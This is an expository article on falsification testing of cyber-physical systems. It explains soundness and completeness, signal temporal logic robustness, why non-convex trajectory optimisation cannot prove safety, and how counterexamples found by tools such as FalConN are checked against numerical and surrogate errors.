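# Soundness and completeness when safety violations are sought by non-convex trajectory optimisation

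## Safety violations, counterexamples and the two guarantees

Falsification is a testing method in which a computer searches for an input that makes a system break a stated safety requirement. Engineers apply it mostly to cyber-physical systems, where software and physical equipment act on each other over time, such as a car with an automatic gearbox or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. They usually test a simulation, and each run yields a number that measures how close the system came to breaking the requirement. An optimiser uses the numbers so far to choose the next input. A run that breaks the requirement gives the engineers a specific failure to examine and repair. If the search finds no violation, the result is much harder to interpret, because there may be a dangerous input that the optimiser never tried.

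### The system and its trajectories

The system under test is the model, simulator or machine whose safety is in question, controller included. At time t it has a state x(t), a list of numbers such as position, speed and selected gear. The controller g reads the state and picks an action a(t). The surroundings contribute an input w(t), which might be a driver's foot on a pedal or an error in a sensor, and the dynamics f turn all of this into the next state:

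x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), w(t)), where a(t) = g(x(t)) and w(t) lies in W.

W is the set of inputs that the test allows. It is bounded because, for example, a throttle can open only so far. The test also restricts the initial state x(0), sometimes to a single value. A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from one initial state and one sequence of inputs, up to the horizon H, when the run stops. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call the outside inputs disturbances and treat the whole simulation as one function from a sequence of disturbances to a sequence of states. With the system and its environment fixed, a tester can vary only the disturbances.

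In continuous time the trajectory is a curve. Many systems of interest are hybrid, meaning that smooth motion alternates with sudden switches such as gear changes, so their trajectories are smooth stretches joined by jumps. For this, the tester only needs to be able to run the system, not to have equations for it.

A safety requirement rules out some bad event. Corso and colleagues contrast it with a liveness requirement, under which some good event must eventually happen. A single recorded trajectory can refute a safety requirement, but no finite recording can refute a liveness requirement without a deadline, since the good event might happen after the recording stops. If the good event has a deadline, a finite recording is enough. For example, one run of 100 seconds can refute the requirement "The vehicle comes within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds".

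### Robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements of this sort. Its smallest statements have the form h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where h is some function of the state, and larger ones combine these with "not", "and", and operators over time such as "always between a and b" and "eventually between a and b". Besides being true or false of a trajectory, an STL formula has a robustness ρ, a number that measures how far the trajectory is from violating the formula. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules. The robustness of h(x(t)) ≥ 0 is the value h(x(t)) itself. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. The operators over time work as follows:

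ρ(always φ between a and b) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t) over all t from a to b

ρ(eventually φ between a and b) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t) over all t from a to b

The robustness of an "always" requirement is the minimum over time of the robustness of the condition it applies to, and that of an "eventually" requirement is the maximum (strictly, an infimum and a supremum in continuous time). A trajectory satisfies the requirement if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative.

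A speed limit illustrates the rules. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks of a yearly competition among falsification tools, one of which is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The tester controls the throttle, between 0 and 100, and the brake, between 0 and 325, while the car's own controller selects the gear. One requirement is that the speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The margin at any moment is 120 minus the speed, so the robustness of "always" is 120 minus the highest speed in the window. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran the car from rest with two inputs. In one run, the throttle closes towards the end of the window, the highest speed in the window is about 119.6, and the robustness is +0.42. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the requirement covers only the first 20 seconds, so this is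 not a violation. In the other run, the throttle stays fully open, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.21. In both runs, the highest speed in the window comes at the twentieth second, so the speed at that instant alone determines the robustness.

Whether a robustness of zero counts as a violation depends on how the requirement is written. The competition uses speed < 120, while Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use speed ≤ 120. A car that peaks at exactly 120 has robustness zero under both versions but violates only the competition's. Only a negative value counts as a violation under both.

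Requirements can also combine several quantities. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. By the rules above, the robustness at any moment is the larger of two margins, horizontal distance minus 500 and vertical distance minus 100. The robustness of the whole flight is the smallest of these momentary values. If the aircraft are 480 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically, the margins are −20 and 30, so the robustness is 30 and the aircraft are still safe.

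### Looking for a violation and proving that there is none

A counterexample is an allowed initial state and input whose trajectory violates the requirement. Falsification is the search for one. Verification is the attempt to prove that none exists. In symbols, the falsifier tries to establish

there exist an allowed x(0) and w such that the trajectory violates φ,

and the verifier tries to establish

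for all allowed x(0) and w, the trajectory satisfies φ.

The two statements are negations of each other, so exactly one is true of any given system. A single unsafe trajectory proves that a violation exists, but checking trajectories one at a time can't prove that there are none, because throttle and brake positions vary continuously and so allow infinitely many inputs. Proving the absence of violations means reasoning about whole sets of trajectories at once, which requires a mathematical model of the system's internals and, as Corso and colleagues note, often scales badly to large problems.

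This is much of the reason engineers took up falsification. Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi (2009), in *Falsification of LTL Safety Properties in Hybrid Systems*, point out that verification is undecidable for hybrid systems in general (no algorithm answers correctly in every case) and that complete methods become impractical beyond a few state dimensions. They write that falsification methods cannot determine that a system is safe, but can produce a violating trajectory when it is unsafe, so that designers can correct the flaw.

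The difference in evidence also shapes the rules of the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, in which tools report that a property "holds" or is "violated". The organisers usually do not know the true answer in advance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that when two tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation. Its answer counts as correct if it produces a valid counterexample and as wrong otherwise. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10. The organisers could hardly have put the burden on the other tool, since anyone can check a counterexample by running a short list of numbers through the network, and "holds" has no equally simple certificate.

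### Soundness and completeness

A falsifier is sound if every counterexample it reports is a real violation by the system under test. It is complete if it returns a counterexample whenever one exists.

Soundness is worthless without some completeness, and vice versa. Correnson and Steinhöfel (2023) observe in *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* that a testing tool that never reports a bug is trivially sound. At the opposite extreme, Meyer imagines in *Soundness and Completeness* a bank so worried about fraud that it rejects every card payment. This stops all fraud but also prevents customers from making legitimate payments, such as for a hotel room.

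Meyer sorts the possible outcomes by crossing reality with verdict. For a falsifier the four cases are these:

| | Tool reports a counterexample | Tool reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **A violation exists** | Caught violation | Missed violation; a complete falsifier rules this out |
| **No violation exists** | False alarm; a sound falsifier rules this out | Correct absence of a report |

The engineer sees whether the falsifier has reported a violation and wants to know whether the system is safe. If a sound falsifier reports a violation, the system is unsafe. When a falsifier that is sound but incomplete reports nothing, the system could be either safe or unsafe.

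The top left cell includes the case where a tool returns a bogus counterexample for a system that has a real flaw somewhere else. Correnson and Steinhöfel define soundness for testing through a yes-or-no question, whether the program has a bug, and by that standard the tool would have answered correctly, though for a bad reason. The definition given above is stricter because it concerns the particular counterexample returned, which makes it more useful to an engineer who wants to repair the fault.

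Completeness depends on what the tool searches over and for how long. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning with Convex Optimization via Graphs of Convex Sets* (2023) applies the same notion to robot path planners, which are complete if they always find a solution when one exists. Its planner represents paths as smooth curves of a chosen degree, and it can fail when a suitable path exists but no curve of that degree follows it. A falsifier that tries only inputs of a certain shape has the same limitation. Correnson and Steinhöfel built a bug finder for a small programming language and proved it sound and complete with a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument. Their definition of completeness requires only that the tool eventually find an existing bug, so an hour without a report does not prove that a program has none.

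If a complete falsifier is also certain to stop, its failure to find a counterexample amounts to a proof of safety, because it would have found one if any existed. *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (2008) describes algorithms that either construct a counterexample or guarantee, in finite time, that none exists for a certain class of inputs. The result covers linear systems, whose next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input. The paper mentions ongoing work on whether a similar result is possible for nonlinear systems.

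### Why the two words change places

Papers in this literature use "sound" and "complete" in apparently opposite senses. Correnson and Steinhöfel call fuzzers, which run a program on streams of generated inputs and report crashes, sound by construction. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, call dynamic analyses, the family to which fuzzers belong, unsound almost by definition. Both groups accept that a reported crash is real and that the tools miss some crashes. But Xie and colleagues use "sound" for a bug detector that finds every error of a certain class, which is called completeness in falsification.

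In *From Soundiness to Soundness*, Smaragdakis traces the confusion to an unstated question about what an analysis claims. An analysis is sound if its claims are true. A bug finder's claim is "this is a violation", and a verifier's is "there are no violations". In Smaragdakis's words, "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". A bug finder is complete if it reports a violation whenever one exists. Equivalently, if it reports none, none exists, which is what soundness means for a verifier whose verdict of "safe" consists in reporting nothing.

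In Meyer's usage, the same mistake can make a program analyser incomplete or unsound, depending on what the analyser is used for. Suppose that it wrongly labels some working code as dead, meaning that the code can never run. If programmers use the analyser for warnings about bad style, the mistake is a false alarm, and the analyser is incomplete. If a compiler uses it to find and delete dead code, the compiler will delete something that the program needs, and the analyser is unsound.

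The swap also appears in work on control. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a procedure that replaces curved constraints with straight-line approximations. It describes this procedure as sound but not complete because it may return spurious counterexamples, which are reported violations that the real system does not reproduce. A falsifier with that fault would be called unsound. The paper fixes the fault by checking whether the original constraints also admit a counterexample in each region where the approximation produced one. It then proves that, for neural networks built from piecewise linear functions, the algorithm returns "unsafe" if and only if a violating input exists, so both guarantees hold.

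Even among verifiers, the meaning of "complete" varies somewhat. *Sciduction* (2012) defines a complete verifier as one that answers "no" whenever the property fails. The developers of PyRAT, one of the tools in the neural-network competition, call it complete for a common class of networks because it always reaches a true-or-false answer given enough time. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) call a verifier incomplete if it may reject a correct program. They train a language model to write programs and judge its attempts with a formal verifier that is incomplete in this sense but sound, so any program it accepts meets its specification on every input. Because the verifier may reject correct programs, they train the model only on accepted ones and avoid methods that would penalise it for rejected ones. Unit tests in the verifier's place would be unsound, because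 a program can pass them all and still be wrong.

Here "sound" and "complete" describe the falsifier unless a sentence says that it concerns a verifier.

### The guarantee that optimisation-based falsifiers lack

Most falsification engines are sound but not complete, and tools built on them inherit this incompleteness. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2024) explain this in *Rampo* for their own tool, which analyses a control program together with the physical system it controls. A program with three branches that runs ten times can take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. Checking routes one by one soon becomes impractical, so Rampo groups them into sets. For each set, it computes a range of control signals and uses an off-the-shelf engine to search that range for a violating trajectory. The range includes every signal the program could send along those routes, and possibly others. If no trajectory within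 the range violates the requirement, no route in the set can violate it, so Rampo can discard the whole set.

The inference is valid, but its premise is that no violating trajectory exists, and Rampo has established only that the engine found none. The two are equivalent only if the engine is complete. Tsujio and colleagues therefore make the soundness and completeness of their tool depend on those of the engine. They write that off-the-shelf engines rely on stochastic optimisation, a partly random search, to deal with non-convex constraints, under which a point can be better than all its neighbours without being the best overall. Such engines are sound but not complete, so Rampo is also sound but not complete. Its positive results remain reliable because it runs the engine again on the physical model joined to the actual control program before it counts a violation as real. A negative result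 can be wrong, since a single search that misses a violation can remove the whole set of routes containing it. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that an empty result from the engine shows the system to be free of violations, but this is true only if the engine is complete.

Calling an engine "not complete" means only that it lacks a guarantee. In practice, it might still find nearly every violation or miss most of them, and the correctness argument does not establish which will happen.

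*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025), a later tool from the same group, relies less on failed searches. Before searching, it computes guaranteed bounds on the robustness of every trajectory in a set and uses them to label the set SAFE, UNSAFE or UNCERTAIN. It discards the SAFE sets using the bounds alone, then searches the others. If the search finds no violation in an UNCERTAIN set, it remains unknown whether the set contains one.

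## Turning the search for a violation into an optimisation problem

To find a counterexample, a falsifier looks for the allowed initial state and inputs that give the lowest robustness. Written out, the problem is to

minimise ρ(x(0), x(1), …, x(H)) over x(0) and w(0), …, w(H−1)

subject to x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(x(t)), w(t)) and w(t) in W for every t, and x(0) in X₀,

where X₀ is the set of allowed initial states. If the lowest possible robustness is negative, the system has a violation. If it is positive, the system is safe up to the horizon.

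An optimiser searching for a violation can stop at any point with negative robustness, even one far from the minimum. To prove safety, it must show that the minimum itself is positive, and whether it can do so depends mainly on whether the problem is convex.

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. When both the function and the set of allowed points are convex, every local minimum is global, so a search that only moves to better nearby points can't get stuck short of the global minimum. Malyuta, Reynolds and colleagues (2021) write in *Optimization for Trajectory Generation* that a convex solver finds a global optimum if any point satisfies the constraints, and otherwise provides a certificate of infeasibility, which is a proof that no such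 point exists. They add that no method guarantees either for general nonlinear problems.

### When finding nothing is a proof

Some falsification problems are convex. Suppose that the dynamics, controller included, are linear, so that x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bw(t) for fixed matrices A and B. The state after k steps is then a weighted sum of the initial state and the inputs so far:

x(k) = Aᵏx(0) + Aᵏ⁻¹Bw(0) + … + Bw(k−1).

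Suppose also that X₀, W and the set of unsafe states are polytopes, meaning regions defined by a finite list of linear inequalities. A linear programming solver can then determine whether the system can be in the unsafe set at step k, because the conditions for this are linear inequalities in x(0) and the inputs. Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, solve one such linear programme for each time step. Any solution contains an initial state and an input for every step, which together make a counterexample. If none of the programmes has a solution, no simulation with that step size can reach the unsafe set before the horizon. The method is therefore both sound and complete for such simulations. Bak and Duggirala applied it to systems with up to 10,914 state variables and found previously unknown violations in benchmark models.

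Bak, Tran and Johnson (2019), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A point circles the origin of a plane, and its coordinates p and q obey dp/dt = q and dq/dt = −p. It starts at p = −5 with q anywhere between 0 and 1, and the unsafe states are those with p = 4. The solver checks every π/4 seconds up to time π. Since p(t) = p(0) cos t + q(0) sin t, the possible values of p are as follows:

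| Time | Possible values of p | Can p equal 4? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | No |
| π/4 | −3.54 to −2.83 | No |
| π/2 | 0 to 1 | No |
| 3π/4 | 3.54 to 4.24 | Yes, from q(0) = 0.66 |

At the first three times, the solver reports that the constraints have no solution. At 3π/4 it finds one and returns the starting point (−5, 0.66).

A reader need not take the solver's word for the negative answers. At time π/2, p equals q(0), which is at most 1, while an unsafe state needs p to be at least 4. Combining these constraints gives 4 ≤ 1, which is false, so they can't all hold. Andersen (2013), in *How to use Farkas’ lemma to say something important about infeasible linear*, problems, explains why a contradiction of this kind is always available. Write the constraints as Az = b with z ≥ 0, where the vector z holds all the unknowns. Farkas' lemma states that they have no solution exactly when some vector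 y satisfies

bᵀy > 0 and Aᵀy ≤ 0.

The vector y is the certificate, and its entries are weights for adding up the constraints. If a solution z existed, yᵀAz would equal yᵀb, which is positive. But Aᵀy has no positive entries and z has no negative ones, so yᵀAz can't be positive. Anyone can check a certificate with a few multiplications and additions, without knowing how the solver found it. In the neural-network competition, only the verdict "violated" comes with evidence this simple. For linear systems, the verdict "safe" also comes with simple evidence, which consists of one certificate per time step.

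Even here, the guarantee covers only the instants that the solver checks. If the unsafe states in the example were those with p = 2, every trajectory would cross them between π/2 and 3π/4, yet all the linear programmes would be infeasible. Other tools close the gaps between instants by enlarging the computed sets, but this produces some false alarms. The guarantee is also subject to rounding error, because Bak and colleagues compute in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Methods with guaranteed error bounds can't handle systems of the size they wanted to analyse.

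### What makes the problem non-convex

Nonlinear dynamics are the most common source of non-convexity. For the one-step system x(1) = x(0)², the pairs (x(0), x(1)) = (0, 0) and (2, 4) are both valid trajectories, but their midpoint (1, 2) is not, so the set of valid trajectories is not convex. Other equality constraints that contain nonlinear functions cause the same problem. A neural-network controller is such a function, so it makes the problem non-convex even if the machine it controls is linear.

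Switches between modes add a different difficulty. When a bouncing ball hits the ground, its vertical velocity v jumps to −0.75v, and two nearly identical throws can produce different numbers of bounces before the time horizon. A tester could fix the sequence of modes in advance and solve one problem per sequence, but there may be very many sequences. One standard benchmark, in which a particle crosses a grid, has 625 cells with different dynamics and roughly 2,500 transitions between them. Fixing the sequence also doesn't make the problem convex. Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019), in *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing*, point out that the time τ spent in each mode is still unknown, and the state at the end of a linear mode depends on τ through the matrix exponential e^(Aτ), which is nonlinear.

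The requirement can itself make the problem non-convex, even for a linear system. The robustness of "always" is a minimum over time, and the falsifier minimises it over the inputs. The order of the two minimisations doesn't matter, so the problem splits into one small problem per time step, as in the method of Bak and Duggirala. The robustness of "eventually" is a maximum over time, and minimising the maximum of several linear functions is a single linear programme. The problem is harder when a maximum contains minima, as in "the system eventually settles and stays settled". Suppose the settled stretch must last 10 samples and may begin at any of 20 times. A trajectory violates the requirement only if each of the 20 possible stretches contains at least one bad sample. Each way of choosing the bad samples gives a convex problem, but there are 10²⁰ ways (many of them redundant, since the stretches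 overlap).

Unsafe sets cause a milder version of this. A car that must stay in its lane can violate the requirement by leaving on the left or the right, and the midpoint between a violation on the left and one on the right may be the centre of the lane. Solving two linear programmes per time step, one for each side, would fix that. No finite number of polytopes can exactly match an unsafe set whose boundary curves inwards.

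Many falsifiers do not use gradients, which indicate how robustness changes with each input. *D4+* (2025) reports that several tools instead use simulated annealing, Bayesian optimisation or the cross-entropy method, which need only the robustness of each trial. Gradients are more often unavailable because the tester can run the system but has no equations for it than because of the shape of the robustness function. A non-convex function can still have useful gradients, and engineers can replace the corners that minima and maxima produce with smooth approximations. The paper therefore overstates the obstacle when it claims that gradient methods cannot minimise robustness because it is neither convex nor smooth in the inputs. With or without gradients, the search does not prove that its best point is the global minimum.

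### Shooting, splicing and collocation

An engineer must also choose which quantities the optimiser may vary directly. In single shooting, it varies only the initial state and the inputs, and a simulator computes the rest. Inputs are curves in continuous time, so the engineer first reduces them to a few numbers. If the throttle and brake of a simulated car may each change every five seconds over a 30-second run, the optimiser has 12 numbers to choose. Every candidate is a complete trajectory of the simulated system, so the dynamics hold automatically, which also makes single shooting the natural choice for a black box. Its weakness is that a small change to an early input often affects the end of a run far more than the same change made late, which makes gradients hard to use.

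Multiple shooting cuts the trajectory into segments that the optimiser can move separately. Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *A Trajectory Splicing Approach to Concretizing Counterexamples for Hybrid Systems*, use it for systems with modes. They start from a sequence of modes that might lead to a violation, with one segment per mode. For segment i, the optimiser chooses the starting state xᵢ and the duration τᵢ, and a simulator computes the end state yᵢ. The constraints place the start of the first segment in the initial set and the end of the last one in the unsafe set. Each segment except the last must also end where a switch to the next mode can occur. Nothing forces the segments to join up, so the optimiser minimises the gaps between them:

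cost = d(r₀(y₀), x₁) + d(r₁(y₁), x₂) + … + d(r_{N−1}(y_{N−1}), x_N).

Here d is a distance and rᵢ is the jump that the state makes at switch i, such as the reversal of the ball's velocity. Every candidate already ends in the unsafe set, and the search tries to turn it into a trajectory the system can follow. If the objective reaches zero, the segments form a real trajectory, and the system is unsafe. In practice the optimiser stops at a small gap, such as 10⁻⁶, and a simulation from the starting state then confirms the violation.

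Zutshi and colleagues add that a positive minimum cost shows that no violating trajectory exists along the given sequence of modes. This is correct for the global minimum, but their solver is guaranteed to find only a local one. In a later paper, *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems*, the same group acknowledges that the splicing search could fail by stopping at a local optimum, and replaces it with a randomised search over a grid of cells.

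Bogomolov and colleagues took 19 falsification problems from four models and first computed an outer bound on the states that the system could reach. They then ran the splicing optimiser with and without that bound as an extra constraint. The optimiser found a violation in all 19 problems with the bound, but in only 7 without it. In the other 12, it failed to close the gaps although violating trajectories existed. In one of the grid problems, however, the optimiser found violations along two mode sequences without the bound and along only one of them with it.

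Direct collocation goes further and makes the state at every grid time a variable. There is no simulator inside the search. Instead, the dynamics become equality constraints between neighbouring states. With dynamics dx/dt = F(x, w), the trapezoidal version requires

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (hₖ/2)(Fₖ + Fₖ₊₁),

where hₖ is the length of the time step and Fₖ is the rate of change at grid point k. The change in state over a step equals the length of the step times the average of the rates at its two ends. For dx/dt = −x with xₖ = 1 and a step of 0.2, the constraint is xₖ₊₁ = 1 − 0.1(1 + xₖ₊₁), which gives 0.818. The exact value is 0.819. Kelly (2017), in *An Introduction to Trajectory Optimization*, teaches the method starting from this trapezoidal rule. Since each constraint involves only two neighbouring grid points, solvers can handle long trajectories efficiently. The engineer can also start the search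 from a guess at the whole path, which is often easier to supply than a good guess at the inputs.

The main differences between the formulations are these:

| Formulation | What the optimiser varies | What a candidate is before the search finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Single shooting | Initial state and inputs | A complete simulated trajectory |
| Multiple shooting or splicing | Start of each segment, with its duration or inputs | Simulated segments with gaps between them |
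| Direct collocation | States and inputs at every grid time | A list of states that may not obey the dynamics |

All three formulations describe the same set of trajectories, apart from differences due to numerical error and the chosen shape of the inputs. Changing the formulation can make a violation easier to find, but it doesn't make a non-convex problem convex.

### What a nonlinear solver reports

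When a solver finds no violation in one of these problems, it may have stopped at a stationary point, where no small allowed change improves the objective to first order. The solver Ipopt then prints "Optimal Solution Found", which means a locally optimal point within the chosen tolerances, according to COIN-OR, the project that distributes it. If the robustness there is positive, no slightly different trajectory is much worse, but a quite different one may still violate the requirement.

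The solver may instead report that the problem is infeasible. This proves safety in the linear case, but not here. Stanford University's *EXIT conditions*, a guide to the messages of the solver SNOPT, states that the message is probably reliable when the constraints are linear. When they are nonlinear, SNOPT reduces the total violation of the constraints as far as it can near its current point, and regions where all the constraints hold may exist elsewhere. Artelys' *Return codes* states that the solver Knitro can also converge to an infeasible point even when the problem has a solution, and recommends trying again from several starting points.

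In collocation, a solver can report "infeasible" for a problem that has solutions. If the only constraints are the dynamics and the input bounds, any allowed input produces a valid trajectory, so a solution exists. "Infeasible" can then mean only that the solver didn't find one or that the discretisation has gone wrong.

The remaining messages describe failures of the search itself. SNOPT may run out of iterations, fall short of the requested accuracy, or fail to improve the current point, most often because the gradients it received were inaccurate. Gradient-free falsifiers usually just reach their simulation limit. An engineer can rerun the search with different settings after any of these failures, but none of them rules out a violation.

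### An example: FalConN

A recent tool combines most of these ingredients. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, wanted the gradients that come with collocation for a system they could only run as a black box. Their tool, FalConN, therefore learns equations for the system and searches those. It works in a loop:

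1. FalConN runs the system under test once with a random input and records the trajectory.
2. It trains a small neural network to predict the rate of change of the state, so that integrating the network's output reproduces the recorded trajectories. Such a model is called a neural ODE. An engineer who knows part of the physics can write that part in directly.
3. It searches for a short formula that imitates the network, built from arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines.
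4. It writes the formula as trapezoidal constraints and asks SNOPT for the input that minimises the robustness.
5. It runs the system under test with that input. If the run violates the requirement, FalConN returns the input as a counterexample. Otherwise it adds the new trajectory to its data and goes back to step 2.

Although the network already describes the dynamics, Kötz and colleagues use the formula from step 3 because SNOPT works best when each constraint involves few variables and has exact derivatives, and a short formula is much simpler to handle than a dense network. They choose among candidate formulas by simulating whole trajectories, because the formula that best matches the rates of change is not always the one that best predicts where the system ends up. They then simulate the chosen formula to obtain an initial guess for SNOPT. This guess already satisfies the dynamics,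 which also lowers the risk of starting near a poor local optimum. They keep the time steps fixed because a solver that could stretch them might create a violation through numerical error alone. SNOPT also needs smooth approximations of the minima and maxima in the robustness, and these approximations are slightly inaccurate.

Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on a magnet that floats above a coil, a benchmark from the 2024 edition of the annual falsification competition. A neural-network controller adjusts the current in the coil to move the magnet to a reference position, and the tester chooses how the reference changes over time. Two of the requirements concern recovery. If the magnet is further from the reference than a set tolerance, then within two seconds it must begin a full second inside that tolerance. The tolerance is 0.005 plus 3% of the reference in one version and 0.005 plus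 4% in the other. Both requirements contain the kind of nesting that produces too many cases to list. The final requirement, NNx, restricts the reference to between 1.95 and 2.05 and covers the first three seconds. The magnet must rise above 3.2 within one second, return to near 2, and stay there.

Each requirement had ten runs, and each run could use the system under test at most ten times in the main loop. Each table entry gives the number of successful runs and the mean number of experiments needed to find a counterexample. The table also shows FReaK, the only other tool that found violations of NNx under both of the competition's rules for inputs. Each tool chooses the shape of its input signals under the free-input rule, and the organisers fix it under the prescribed-input rule. FalConN used free inputs.

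| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK, free inputs | FReaK, prescribed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, 3% | 10 of 10; 3.0 | 10 of 10; 2.0 | 10 of 10; 37.2 |
| Recovery, 4% | 10 of 10; 2.4 | 10 of 10; 30.9 | 10 of 10; 534.0 |
| NNx | 6 of 10; 4.8 | 10 of 10; 192.3 | 10 of 10; 165.3 |

For the 4% requirement, FalConN's advantage is very large. Of the other tools with reported results, only FReaK succeeded in every run. Three others succeeded in two to six of their ten runs, after roughly 500 to 960 experiments on average, and ARIsTEO succeeded in one run, after 55 experiments. The 3% requirement is easy enough that random inputs violated it in every run, after 38.6 experiments on average under the free-input rule, and FReaK needed slightly fewer experiments than FalConN. Kötz and colleagues took the other tools' figures from the competition's report and did not rerun the tools. The counts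 also leave out the computing time FalConN spends on training and optimisation, so a low count matters most when each run of the real system takes a lot of time or money.

On NNx, FalConN found a violation in six of its ten runs. The system and requirement were the same in every run, so FalConN missed an existing violation in the other four. An engineer who ran the tool only once might well have missed it too. FReaK found a violation in every run on the same requirement, but it used far more experiments, and the results don't show how often FalConN would have succeeded with a larger budget.

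Kötz and colleagues found that when FalConN needed more than one iteration, the most common cause was that SNOPT had terminated unsuccessfully. They attribute these failures to the highly nonlinear way the dynamics and the requirement interact. The learned model was less often the cause, even though it begins with a single trajectory, and the formulas approximated the neural networks well in the regions that mattered.

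Kötz and colleagues also score their method more strictly than an engineer would. Sometimes SNOPT failed to converge, but the input it had reached still violated the requirement on the real system. They call these cases flukes and add them to the training data, but don't count them as successes because they wanted to measure how often the method worked as intended. The reported rates may therefore understate how often a run produced a real violation.

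## Why a violation that is found counts, and how it is checked

One counterexample proves a system unsafe, provided the test allows the counterexample's initial state and input, the system under test really follows its trajectory, and the robustness of that trajectory is negative. None of these conditions concerns the optimiser, so even a search that never converges proves the system unsafe if its last point meets them with a robustness of −0.01. This is still true if the global minimum is −5, although the engineer has then found a mild violation and missed a severe one.

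A violation also counts regardless of how the search found it. ATheNA, a tool in the annual falsification competition, guides its search with a mixture of the robustness and a formula that its developers write for each requirement. One requirement is that the simulated car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. According to Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, the developers gave the robustness a weight of zero for this requirement, so the search only pushes the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%, and the brake towards its maximum. ATheNA still found violations in four of ten runs with free inputs and in all ten with prescribed inputs, and an independent check confirmed all of them.

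Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model to propose the inputs. A simulator runs each proposal and a separate program computes the robustness, so an error in the language model's reasoning about the car only wastes a simulation. On six of the competition's requirements, the first proposal usually produced a violation. GLLMPro, a similar tool that Khandait and colleagues describe in their 2026 report, also discards any proposal outside the permitted ranges before simulating it.

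A falsifier can therefore be sound even if its search is little more than guesswork, as long as the three conditions hold. These conditions can fail in several ways.

### Numerical error

A solver treats an equality constraint as satisfied when its two sides differ by less than some tolerance. With collocation or splicing, the trajectory it returns can therefore contain small jumps that the real system can't make. If deviations in the system grow tenfold every second, a jump of 10⁻⁶ becomes a deviation of 1 after six seconds. Near a switch between modes, a tiny jump can also determine whether the switch happens.

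Collocation also introduces an error because it advances time in steps of finite length h. The trapezoidal rule has a local error of order h³, meaning the error made in a single step. Covering a fixed stretch of time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/h, so the accumulated, or global, error is of order h². The equation dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1, shows the difference:

| Calculation | Result | Exact value | Error |
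|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.2 | 0.81818 | 0.81873 | 0.00055 |
| One step of 0.1 | 0.90476 | 0.90484 | 0.00008 |
| Two steps of 0.1 | 0.81859 | 0.81873 | 0.00014 |

Halving the step divides the error of a single step by about seven here (eight in the limit of very short steps), but divides the error at time 0.2 by only four. Kötz and colleagues used steps of 0.2 seconds for the two recovery requirements on the levitating magnet and 0.1 seconds for NNx. They note that fixed steps make their method sensitive to stiffness, where some quantities in a system change much faster than others.

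Even when the computed states are exact, a tool that checks only sampled times can miss what happens between them. With an "always" requirement, it can miss a violation, but any violation it reports is real, because failing at one sampled time is enough to violate the requirement. With an "eventually" requirement, it can report a false violation, because the required event may happen between two samples.

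A further error comes from smoothing. Kötz and colleagues replace the minimum of m numbers with

smooth min(a₁, …, aₘ) = −(1/k) log(e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−kaₘ)),

where log is the natural logarithm and a larger k gives a closer approximation. Let a be the true minimum. The sum includes the term e^(−ka), and none of its m terms is larger, so it lies between e^(−ka) and m·e^(−ka). The smooth minimum must then lie between a − log(m)/k and a. It is never too high, but it can be too low by as much as log(m)/k.

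The recovery requirements cover 1 to 37 seconds, or 181 samples at steps of 0.2 seconds. Kötz and colleagues set k = 2, so the smooth minimum over these samples can be too low by up to log(181)/2, or about 2.6. If the margin were 2.5 at every sample, the smoothed value would be −0.1, and a trajectory that was safe by a wide margin would look like a violation. An error of 2.6 is also larger than the range of the magnet's reference position, which runs from 1 to 3. In the 3% version of the requirement, the permitted deviation at a reference of 1 is 0.035, and keeping the worst-case error below that would require a k of about 150. The smoothed function would then have nearly the same sharp corners as the original. Kötz and colleagues chose k = 2 as a compromise.

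The smoothed maximum has the opposite error and can be too high by log(m)/k. In a requirement that nests "always" and "eventually", the two errors may partly cancel, so the smoothed robustness can have the wrong sign whether it is positive or negative.

### Errors in a surrogate

A tool that searches a surrogate model can find a violation that exists only in the surrogate. Kötz and colleagues warn that this can happen where their training data contain no trajectories. The risk is greater than one would expect from the surrogate's average accuracy, because an optimiser searches for the lowest robustness anywhere, and some of the lowest values may be the surrogate's mistakes.

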